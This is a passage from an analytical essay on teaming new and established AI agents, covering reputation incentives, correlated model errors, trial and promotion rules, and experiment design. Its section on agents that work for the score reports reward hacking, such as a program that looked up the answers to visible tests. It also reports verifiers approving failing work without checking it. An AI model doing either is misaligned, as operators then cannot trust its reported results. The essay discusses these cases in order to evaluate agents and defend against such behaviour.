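Agents may not work even when effort is only a small burden. If customers believe that no one ever makes an effort, and a good unit doesn't change their minds, they pay nothing, so no agent has a reason to make an effort. This outcome is always possible in the fuller model. Hiring a newcomer therefore makes effort possible but doesn't guarantee it. Similarly, selfish players in CoopEval could have sustained cooperation through reputation but mostly didn't.

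Both models assume that ability makes no difference without effort, which is unrealistic for a tester that finds some bugs even when careless. An appendix covers an able agent that succeeds 50% of the time without effort and 80% with it. Alone, the agent makes an effort only until its first success, which proves that it is able. Hiring a newcomer gives it a reason to continue making an effort. The paper's sample numbers for this case don't meet its own conditions, because an agent known to be able could earn 0.6 per period by leaving the market and only 0.5 by staying. The conditions hold if, for example, the outside income is 0.35 and half of the newcomers are able.

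The owner can charge for the firm only because a junior that leaves loses the clients who know its work. Bar-Isaac notes that professional firms in Britain often bar departing partners from serving the firm's clients for two, three or even five years. Bar-Isaac also observes that law partners tend to specialise in the same field. The usual explanation is that they can then monitor one another, but sharing a field also makes it harder for clients to tell their contributions apart. These facts make the assumptions plausible for law firms, but the paper has no data on whether partners with juniors work harder than partners without them.

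### Other reasons to mix experience, or not to

An employer can also keep others uncertain about a worker without hiring anyone. Bar-Isaac cites Seonghoon Jeon (1996) for the idea that employers may release information about workers more slowly to keep them concerned about their reputations. An operator could do this by publishing an agent's results only once every 50 jobs. Until then, however, other operators would have to choose agents without knowing those results.

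An agent that is about to leave the market has a reason to keep its name good until the end if it can sell the name, according to the summary of Steven Tadelis (2001) and related work in *Inter- vs Intra-generational Production Teams* (Breton, St-Amour and Vencatachellum, 2002). This incentive works if customers don't notice the sale. For AI agents, that would mean letting a provider sell a trusted account to a stranger, and the account's record would then describe the wrong agent. In a 1999 model, Tadelis also found that some good sellers always end up selling their names to bad buyers. In Bar-Isaac's model, the incentive works even if customers know exactly who owns the firm, as long as they can't tell who made which unit.

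Breton and colleagues give a reason for mixed pairs that is separate from effort: they help the employer learn whether a newcomer is productive. Workers in their model are either productive or unproductive, and the employer sees only the pair's total output, which depends partly on luck. Suppose luck plays no part. If two newcomers produce one unit between them, the employer can't tell which of them was productive. But if a newcomer works with an established agent known to be productive, the employer can tell, because the pair produces two units if the newcomer is productive and one if it isn't.

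In the simulations, which include luck, more wages were close to the workers' true productivity with mixed-age pairs than with same-age pairs. Productive young workers preferred mixed pairs, while unproductive ones preferred to work with someone their own age. An operator that offers newcomers established partners might therefore attract better newcomers, if the newcomers' providers know how good their agents are.

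In *Incentives for Effort with Team Production*, Lun (2016) credits this research with showing that young workers in mixed pairs make more effort. But the workers in Breton and colleagues' theory can't choose their effort. This theory instead complements Bar-Isaac's, because a joint result is a good test of the newcomer only if the established partner does its part, and Bar-Isaac explains why it might.

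Lun extends Bar-Isaac's model by adding bad luck and letting a manager supervise two workers. In simulations, managers and young workers both made an effort when effort was a small burden, many agents felt that burden, and bad luck was rare. When effort was a larger burden, agents made an effort only as managers if bad luck was rare and only as young workers if it was common. This suggests that noisy results especially weaken senior agents' motivation. However, Lun's managers receive a retirement bonus if at least one of their teams succeeds, so they don't depend on selling a firm to a successful junior.

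Some other theories favour more similar teammates. Yildirim (2025), in *The economics of career concerns in teamwork*, argues that organisations can raise effort by making members care about their collective reputation, partly by putting talented people together. This doesn't rule out newcomers, because a newcomer can be promising and still unproven. In the table for the machine, the reliable senior's motive was also stronger at 75% than at 50%. *The Effect of Career Concerns on Team Assignment* models an employer who assigns different types of agents to project teams. The best assignment depends on what the employer can learn about performance, and the employer sometimes prefers uniform teams.

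Who chooses the newcomer also matters. Glazer and Segendorff (2001), in *Reputation in Team Production*, show that a leader who cares about reputation may prefer a partner who is unlikely to do the right thing. Suppose a project succeeds if either of them does the right thing, and the leader is equally likely to be someone who always does or someone who never does. After a success with a partner who does the right thing 90% of the time, the probability that the leader is the reliable type rises only to 53%. With a partner who does so 10% of the time, it rises to 91%. Bar-Isaac avoids this problem by assuming that owners can't tell juniors apart. An operator can avoid it by choosing the newcomer instead of letting the established agent choose.

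### Who profits from the newcomer's good name

Suppose the repair team has an established tester and a new coder. If one provider supplies both, Bar-Isaac's arrangement may already exist. When the tester skips its checks and the patch fails, the operator thinks less of the coder, and the provider loses some of the coder's future fees.

However, the provider may know how good its coder is. The 0.45 that the senior lost by idling is an average of 0.81 if the machine is good and 0.09 if it is bad. If effort costs 0.1 and customers' expectations stay the same, an owner who knows that the machine is bad will idle. The theory therefore works as described only if the provider shares the operator's doubt about the newcomer. That is most plausible soon after a release, before the provider has seen much of its new agent's real work.

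If the coder comes from another provider, the tester's provider loses nothing when the coder looks bad, so the operator would have to offer that provider a share of the coder's later fees. In the machine example, a senior who owned a share of the second-period income would lose only that share of the 0.45. With an effort cost of 0.1, she would need more than 22% of the income to make effort worthwhile. If the machine had a 95% chance of being good, she would need 33%. Giving the tester's provider a share of the coder's fees would also reduce the reward that the coder's own provider gets for good work.

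The operator would have to commit to the share before the work begins. Otherwise it could cut the tester's fee once the coder's reputation had improved, as happens to the helpful planner in *Career Concerns in Teams*. The owner in Bar-Isaac's model likewise commits to the sale price in advance.

The coder must also be unable to take its reputation elsewhere without paying. A public registry makes this harder to enforce, because any operator can read the coder's record and hire the coder directly. An operator's private record is more like the law firm's list of clients, because the coder has no reputation with anyone else. But the operator controls that record, so it would have to collect the payment and pass it on to the tester's provider.

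Free identity resets are less of a problem, because the established agents in Bar-Isaac's model still work even when failed agents can start again under a new name. But the failed agents then mix with the real newcomers, which is why only a third of the apparent newcomers in the example were competent, instead of half. Honest newcomers therefore earn less, as they do when they pay dues.

### Whether the established agent responds

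Bar-Isaac's senior works less when effort is unrewarded because effort is a burden to her. A provider has a similar reason to limit effort, since it pays for its agent's computation. But it often sets one default level of effort for all its customers, and it won't raise that default to protect one coder's reputation in one team. For the pairing to restore effort, the provider would need to adjust effort for that job or have enough newcomers' reputations at stake to make raising the default worthwhile.

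The theory barely covers a model that only reads about the arrangement in its prompt. For example, an operator could tell the tester that the coder's next contract depends on this patch. Judging by the earlier experiments with incentives in prompts, this would probably have little effect unless the tester's payoff in its task included a share of the coder's later earnings. RepuNet and CoopEval can't settle the question because neither gave any agent a share of a partner's later earnings.

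Some models also help when they don't benefit from it, as Fable 5 often did with a scripted partner. If such a model worked harder beside a newcomer, it might just be helping a weaker teammate. To find out whether the established agent's stake in the newcomer's earnings made the difference, an operator would have to vary that stake while keeping the same newcomer.

### What a bad newcomer costs

Bar-Isaac assumes that the pair's output is the sum of what each member produces, so a bad newcomer doesn't spoil the senior's work. He chose this assumption to show that teamwork can raise effort even when it has no technical advantage. In software repair, by contrast, a bad coder can ruin the patch however careful the tester is.

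Bar-Isaac reports that similar results hold for other kinds of joint production. Suppose a patch works only if both agents do their part. When it fails, the operator can't tell whose fault it was. The established agent then works if

λg(1 − λ) / (1 − gλ) > c.

With g = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.41, slightly less than the 0.45 for separate units. The motive therefore remains, but the patch works only 45% of the time, compared with 90% if the newcomer were certain to do its part. An operator that needs the patch to work should prefer a newcomer that is probably good, or try the pair on repairs where a failure does little harm.

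### When exact credit removes the motive

Bar-Isaac's remedy works only if the operator remains unsure who did what, and credit methods try to remove that uncertainty. If the operator can show that the newcomer did its part and the established agent didn't, the newcomer keeps its good reputation, and the established agent loses nothing by idling.

That needn't matter if the operator can pay for what it has measured. In Bar-Isaac's models, reputation has to motivate the senior because no contract can depend on quality. If the operator could trace good work to the established agent, it could pay that agent a bonus and wouldn't need the newcomer to motivate it. Problems arise when the operator measures enough to tell that the newcomer wasn't to blame for bad work but doesn't change what it pays the established agent.

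Suppose the operator can tell who produced what in a fraction q of jobs and pays the established agent a bonus B for each good unit it can trace to it. With the numbers from the first example, the established agent works if

0.45(1 − q) + 0.9qB > 0.1.

Without a bonus, the pairing stops working once the operator can trace more than about 78% of the results. At 90%, the newcomer's reputation provides a motive worth only 0.045, but adding a bonus of 0.07 is enough to sustain effort. If the operator can trace everything, the bonus has to be a little more than 0.11. Better tracing would therefore reduce effort unless the operator also added a modest bonus.

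But individual records don't always protect the newcomer. Bar-Isaac notes that the senior's work can even be visible, as long as the junior can prove itself only when the senior makes an effort. Suppose an established planner hands a new coder a reworded bug report instead of a diagnosis. The coder writes a bad patch, which is logged under its name, and its record suffers even though the planner caused the failure.

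The same can happen with leave-one-out credit. In the earlier example, if the planner contributes nothing, the coder's leave-one-out credit drops from 90 to 60 and its Shapley credit drops from 63.3 to 50. Both methods measure what the coder added to this team, which is less without a proper plan. If the planner's provider had a stake in the coder's future, copying these figures into the coder's record would give the planner a reason to work. A more careful operator would see that the planner's own leave-one-out credit was zero and judge the coder less harshly. That would be fairer to the coder, but it would remove the planner's reason to work unless the operator also cut the planner's pay.

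An operator might try to hide who contributed what. For example, it could have an established tester and a new one submit a single list of bugs that doesn't show who found each one. This pair fits the theory better than a team of a planner, a coder and a tester, whose separate roles make their work easier to distinguish. Koch and Morgenstern also found that leaving contributors unnamed can prevent sabotage.

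But an operator that keeps logs for security or debugging will be tempted to read them after the job to decide whether the newcomer deserves another. If the established agent's provider expects this, it won't count on the newcomer taking the blame. To avoid this, the operator would have to give up the logs or have someone else hold them, which would make it harder for the operator to detect a skipped security check.

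Most operators would probably do better to pay the established agent for work they can easily verify, and to rely on the newcomer's reputation only for work they can't observe, such as the thought a tester puts into choosing which tests to write.

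## Building and testing teams of new and established agents

If an operator adds a newcomer to a team and failures fall, the established agent may have started working harder, as Bar-Isaac's theory predicts. But two agents can also fail less often than one because they make different mistakes, even if neither works harder. The choice of the next newcomer depends on the explanation, because the operator needs one whose ability is in doubt to motivate the established agent, but one that fails on different jobs to make the team more reliable without extra effort. A new agent built on the same model as its teammate may fail on the same jobs.

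### How much different mistakes help

Suppose two testers check the same patches and each misses 10% of the bugs. If their misses were independent, only 1% of bugs would get past both. In general, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) measured this kind of correlation among 17 models that answer questions about images. It averaged 0.67 for two models from the same family and 0.53 for two from different families. At those values, both testers would miss the same bug 7.0% of the time if they came from one family and 5.8% of the time if they came from two. Mixing families helps, but the rate is still far above 1%.

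The newcomer from another family also has to miss fewer than about 14% of bugs to be a better choice than a second tester from the same family. If it misses 20%, the pair misses 8.4%, which is more than two testers from the same family miss together when each misses 10% alone.

Other kinds of work show similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another. More accurate models had more errors in common, so mixing models may help less as agents improve.

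*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) tested whether an operator should take this overlap into account when choosing a team. It rated 11 small open models on their accuracy, how often they failed on the same questions, and how similarly they spread their confidence over the possible answers. Teams of three chosen on all these measures averaged 75.52% on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, compared with 74.72% for teams of the three most accurate models and about 71.9% for random teams. Most of the improvement over random choice therefore came from picking accurate models. The paper proves that a team with lower average accuracy can do better if its members' errors overlap little enough, but in the experiments accuracy carried about eight times as much weight as the overlap in errors.

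### What a weak teammate costs

The damage a weak newcomer can do depends on its role. In *Achilles Heel of Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a form of free-riding in which a provider charges for a strong model but runs a weaker one. They built teams from GPT-4o and replaced the model in one role at a time with a LLaMA model. An honest but weak newcomer would affect the team in the same way, so the results also help in deciding which role to give one.

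When the researchers replaced the model in what they call the coding role, performance on programming problems fell by 20% in a team built with the AgentVerse framework, 78% in Reflexion and 79% in Multi-Agent Debate. Performance stayed about the same when they replaced the model in other roles. The largest losses probably came from using the weakest substitute, LLaMA 2 7B, which solved 12.8% of the problems alone, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o. With a substitute that solved 79.3% alone, even the more fragile teams generally lost less than 10%.

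In Multi-Agent Debate, the critical role was the moderator, which hears two debaters and delivers the final solution. Replacing the debaters with weaker models improved the team's score. The researchers suggest that free-riding may do less harm when agents compete. A simpler explanation is that one debater was instructed to disagree with the first solution, whether or not it was right. A first solution from GPT-4o was usually right, so a debater that argued badly was less likely to persuade the moderator to reject it.

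These models are several generations old, but the performance of newer ones also depends heavily on their role. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tried all 16 ways of using four models as planner and executor (the agent that carries out the plan). They compared each mixed team with two single-model teams that split the same budget. On software repairs, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 did 44 points better than the split budget, while the same two models in opposite roles did 8.1 points worse. Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 did 36 points worse, although Opus was the most expensive of the four. On financial questions, where all four models had similar scores, mixing made almost no difference.

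The paper's introduction describes the 44 and the −36 as results for the same pair in opposite roles, but its detailed results show that they come from different pairs. Even the smaller reversal, from 44 to −8.1, means that a good record as a planner is weak evidence that an agent will code well. An operator should keep a separate record for each role.

In a three-agent search team from *Dr. MAS* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model was the verifier, the top-level agent, while 3-billion-parameter models searched and wrote the answers. The team did almost as well as one that used the larger model for all three roles, and it cost 41.8% less. As in the debate, having a capable agent make the final decision mattered most.

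*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested all 27 ways of assigning an Anthropic, a Google and an OpenAI model to the roles of planner, executor and verifier. One mixed team, with a Google planner and the Anthropic model in the other two roles, passed 26.7% of its runs. The all-Anthropic team passed 22.7% at almost twice the cost. Each team had only 75 runs, so the difference is 20 passes against 17. The ranking of the teams also changed almost completely when the researchers generated new versions of the tasks. The evidence for the mixed team's lower cost is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its higher pass rate.

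### Whether a team listens to its best member

A newcomer can also harm a team by talking a better teammate out of the right answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four models discuss each problem for four rounds and then vote. They report that teams fell short of their expert by up to 41.1%, even when told who the expert was. But on standard test questions, the "expert" was whichever model did best on that problem, so the teams were being compared with an operator that always picks the right member. The table also gives the best single model's score. Each figure is a percentage of 100 problems.

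| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

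Teams that received no hint did clearly worse than their best model only in mathematics. With a hint, they beat that model on four of the five tests. A performance record couldn't supply such a good hint, because it shows only who is usually best, while the researchers used the answer key to choose whom the team should trust on each problem.

Tasks in which one agent really did know more provide stronger evidence of dilution. In one, a team ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the Moon, and one agent had the official reasoning. Even when the others knew this, the team's errors were 82% larger than the expert's alone. The other agents tended to propose compromises, and teams that compromised more did worse. The problem also grew as teams went from two agents to eight. Pappu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini for these tasks, and newer models may defer more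 readily to an expert.

The same tendency to compromise can protect a team from a bad newcomer. When one agent was told to sabotage the ranking, the results got only slightly worse. An operator who trusts the established agent can avoid much of the dilution by letting that agent make the final decision instead of holding a vote, but this gives up some of the protection.

Sharing information without having to agree may avoid the problem. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents using different models shared notes through a common hub. The weaker models gained most, and even the strongest did a few points better than alone. Other results for mixed teams vary with the task. On logic problems, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that mixed teams of eight beat the best single-model team of that size by up to 14.28 points. But in *Benchmarking Open-Ended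 Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), six mixed teams scored on average 3.3 points lower on coordination than the same models in single-model teams, though they typically did better on the basic tasks. An operator therefore has to test a newcomer rather than assume it will help because it uses a different model.

### Admitting a newcomer

#### Choose a role with a reliable check

A newcomer that starts as the tester can't write a bad patch, but its mistakes are harder to see than a coder's. A coder's bad patch may fail a test, whereas if a tester approves one without checking it, there is no sign of a problem until the software breaks.

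The verifiers in TeamBench often did this. They approved 49.4% of the work that failed the automatic tests, or 22.3% if runs without a verdict count as not approved. Some didn't look at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete. In one set of tests, removing the verifier raised the team's average partial score by 5.5 points. That team used Gemini 3 Flash, which approved 77% of failing work, the most of the three models compared. *Global Coherence* (2026), however, reanalysed results from six models and found that removing the verifier lowered the share of tasks passed by 11 to 12 points. A verifier can therefore be worthwhile, but an operator shouldn't rely on its approval alone when admitting a newcomer.

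A newcomer could work as a coder if the operator has good automatic tests. It could also work as a second tester while the established tester still checks everything. Then the bugs it misses do no extra harm, and the operator can confirm the ones it reports by reproducing them.

#### Run trial tasks

Suppose an established coder succeeds on 90% of repairs. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new coder is good, with a success rate of 98%, and a 70% chance that it is poor, with a rate of 60%. Its expected success rate is therefore

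0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 60% = 71%.

A good coder is more likely to pass each trial, so every success raises the chance that the newcomer is good. After n successes in a row, that chance is

0.3 × 0.98ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.98ⁿ + 0.7 × 0.6ⁿ).

| Successful trials, with no failures | Chance that the newcomer is good | Expected success on the next job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 71% |
| 1 | 41% | 76% |
| 2 | 53% | 80% |
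| 3 | 65% | 85% |
| 4 | 75% | 89% |
| 5 | 83% | 92% |

The newcomer overtakes the established coder after its fifth success. A poor coder is 20 times as likely to fail as a good one, so the newcomer needs about six further successes to make up for a single failure.

Testing a newcomer on up to five real jobs, and stopping at the first failure, loses the operator an average of 0.37 successful repairs compared with giving those jobs to the established coder. Only a third of newcomers pass all five, and those that do are on average less than 2 percentage points better than the established coder. If the operator never checks them again, it needs about 70 more jobs to make up the loss. Old repairs with known answers can test a newcomer without putting real jobs at risk, as long as the newcomer hasn't seen the answers.

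#### Set the promotion rule in advance

A rule of five successes in five trials promotes 90% of good newcomers and 8% of poor ones. An operator that instead keeps testing until it sees five successes in a row in effect ignores earlier failures, and will promote 48% of poor newcomers within 20 trials. Names that are easy to create cause the same problem even under the stricter rule, because a poor newcomer that can try under ten names has a 55% chance of passing at least once.

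The rule should also specify when the newcomer loses its promotion. About one in six newcomers that pass all five trials is poor, and the figures above imply that the operator should return to the established coder if the newcomer fails its next job.

#### Keep a fallback

Suppose the newcomer writes each patch first, and the established coder takes over if a check rejects it. An untested newcomer succeeds only 71% of the time, but if the check catches 90% of bad patches, the operator gets a working patch about 95% of the time. If the check catches only half, as the TeamBench verifiers did when they gave a verdict, that falls to 84%, which is worse than the 90% from using the established coder alone. The check has to catch at least 72% of bad patches to match the established coder. These figures assume that the check never rejects good patches and that the established coder still succeeds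 on 90% of the jobs the newcomer failed. The second assumption is optimistic, since those jobs are likely to be harder.

The fallback also has to work when the newcomer gives no usable answer. In *Achilles Heel*, teams built with the Camel framework usually completed none of their tasks if an agent disconnected, because the software had no way to handle a missing reply. But in a team built with CrewAI, the weakest substitute wrote answers that the software probably couldn't read, so another agent supplied the final code and the team's score held up.

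### Agents that work for the score

All these calculations assume that passing a trial means doing the job properly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 30 programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating system. The agents could run visible tests of each feature separately. Hidden tests then combined the features, as a real user would. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

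In one case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. That seems too broad, because an agent may have tried to make the features work together and failed, which could explain why weaker models had larger gaps. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counted specific exploits, such as changing a task's constraints to make it easier. Exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

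An operator deciding whether to promote a newcomer can treat cheating and inability alike, because both produce a bad patch. But the operator should record misconduct as proven only if there is evidence of an exploit, not just a low score on hidden tests.

Gaming can make a trial almost useless. In the earlier example, suppose a poor coder still succeeds on 60% of repairs but can get 90% of its patches past the visible tests. After five passes, the newcomer's expected success rate is 75%, instead of 92%. The newcomer would need 26 passes in a row to overtake the established coder. Using hidden tests therefore helps much more than running more trials with visible ones. The trial tasks should also be as long as the real jobs, because testing only short programs would have missed most of the gap in SpecBench.

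Even an honest trial may overstate how hard a newcomer will work later, because in Holmström's model the motive to work is strongest at the start. The provider could also switch to a cheaper model after the trial. Once the newcomer is promoted, the operator can keep testing it by mixing in old jobs with known answers, without saying which ones they are.

### An experiment that separates effort from selection

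The studies of mixed teams vary the models but not the agents' track records, so they can't show whether a track record makes an established agent work harder when teamed with a newcomer. An experiment on real work would need to vary the team, the track records and what the agents know about them.

The operator could run teams of two established agents and teams of one established agent and one newcomer. Each kind of team would work under three conditions: no record, a record the agents don't know about, and a record they know about. This gives six groups.

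The operator would fix which agents get which jobs before the experiment, so that the effects of job assignment can't be mistaken for differences in effort. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, where they assigned coding tasks in advance in one experiment and let the agents choose in another. But each team consisted of copies of the same model, so they didn't test teams whose members differed in ability.

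Even when assignments are fixed, the record needs real consequences. The operator could truthfully tell the informed agents that the results will determine who gets the next set of jobs, but measure only the current set. The agents' payoff in the task should include their earnings from those later jobs, since models have mostly ignored rewards that a prompt only mentions. To test Bar-Isaac's theory, an established agent's payoff should also include a share of its teammate's later earnings.

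| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Secret record and no record | A flaw in the experiment, because the agents' situation is the same |
| Known record and secret record, in the same kind of team | The agents respond to the record, either by working harder or by gaming the score |
| The response in mixed teams and in established teams | Having a newcomer changes how strongly the agents respond |
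| Fixed jobs and jobs assigned by record, in an extra group | Selection changes the result |

Comparing mixed teams directly with established ones wouldn't isolate the effect of motivation, because newcomers may be worse at the task or make different mistakes. Comparing how each kind of team responds to knowing the record largely removes this problem, since each team has the same agents whether or not the record is known.

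The extra text that tells agents about the record might also make them more careful whatever it said, which could produce a false effect. The uninformed agents should therefore get a notice of the same length about something irrelevant. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* shows why such controls matter. On mathematics problems, agents that saw irrelevant answers from other problems improved about as much as agents that reconsidered their own answers. Much of the improvement that researchers had credited to debate therefore seems to come from a second attempt.

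Gains from extra computation can also look like a benefit of teamwork. When *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team with a single agent at equal cost, the team's success rate was only 1.5 percentage points higher, which could easily be chance. In the experiment with new and established agents, forcing every group to use the same amount of computation would hide any change in effort, so the operator should give all groups the same maximum and record how much they use.

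The experiment should mainly measure failures on hidden tests, and also count the planted bugs found. If the informed agents use more computation and fail less often, they are probably working harder. If only their recorded scores improve, they are probably gaming the record.

#### How many tasks it needs

Suppose the operator expects a known record to cut failures from 20% to 10%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting this change, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none. The number of independent tasks needed in each group is approximately

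n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With these rates, n is about 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196.

Smaller effects require many more tasks. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 15% takes about 900 tasks in each group. It also takes more tasks to show that the record's effect depends on having a newcomer in the team than to show that the record has an effect. If a known record cuts failures from 20% to 10% in mixed teams and has no effect in established ones, the operator needs about 450 tasks in each of four groups (mixed and established teams, each with a secret or known record).

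Repeating a task provides less information than adding a new one. If the operator runs 20 tasks ten times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 runs provide only about as much information as 36 independent ones. But a single run of each task is noisy too. In TeamBench, 28.9% of team-task pairings switched between passing and failing on a newly generated version of the task. It is therefore best to use many different tasks and give every group the same ones, so that no group benefits from an easier batch.

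This version of the experiment tests only what agents do when they read about a record. To test providers, the operator would have to tell some of them about the record and see whether those providers run a better model or allow more computation. To test the training route, a developer would have to train copies of the same model with and without the record in the reward and compare them on jobs neither copy had seen.
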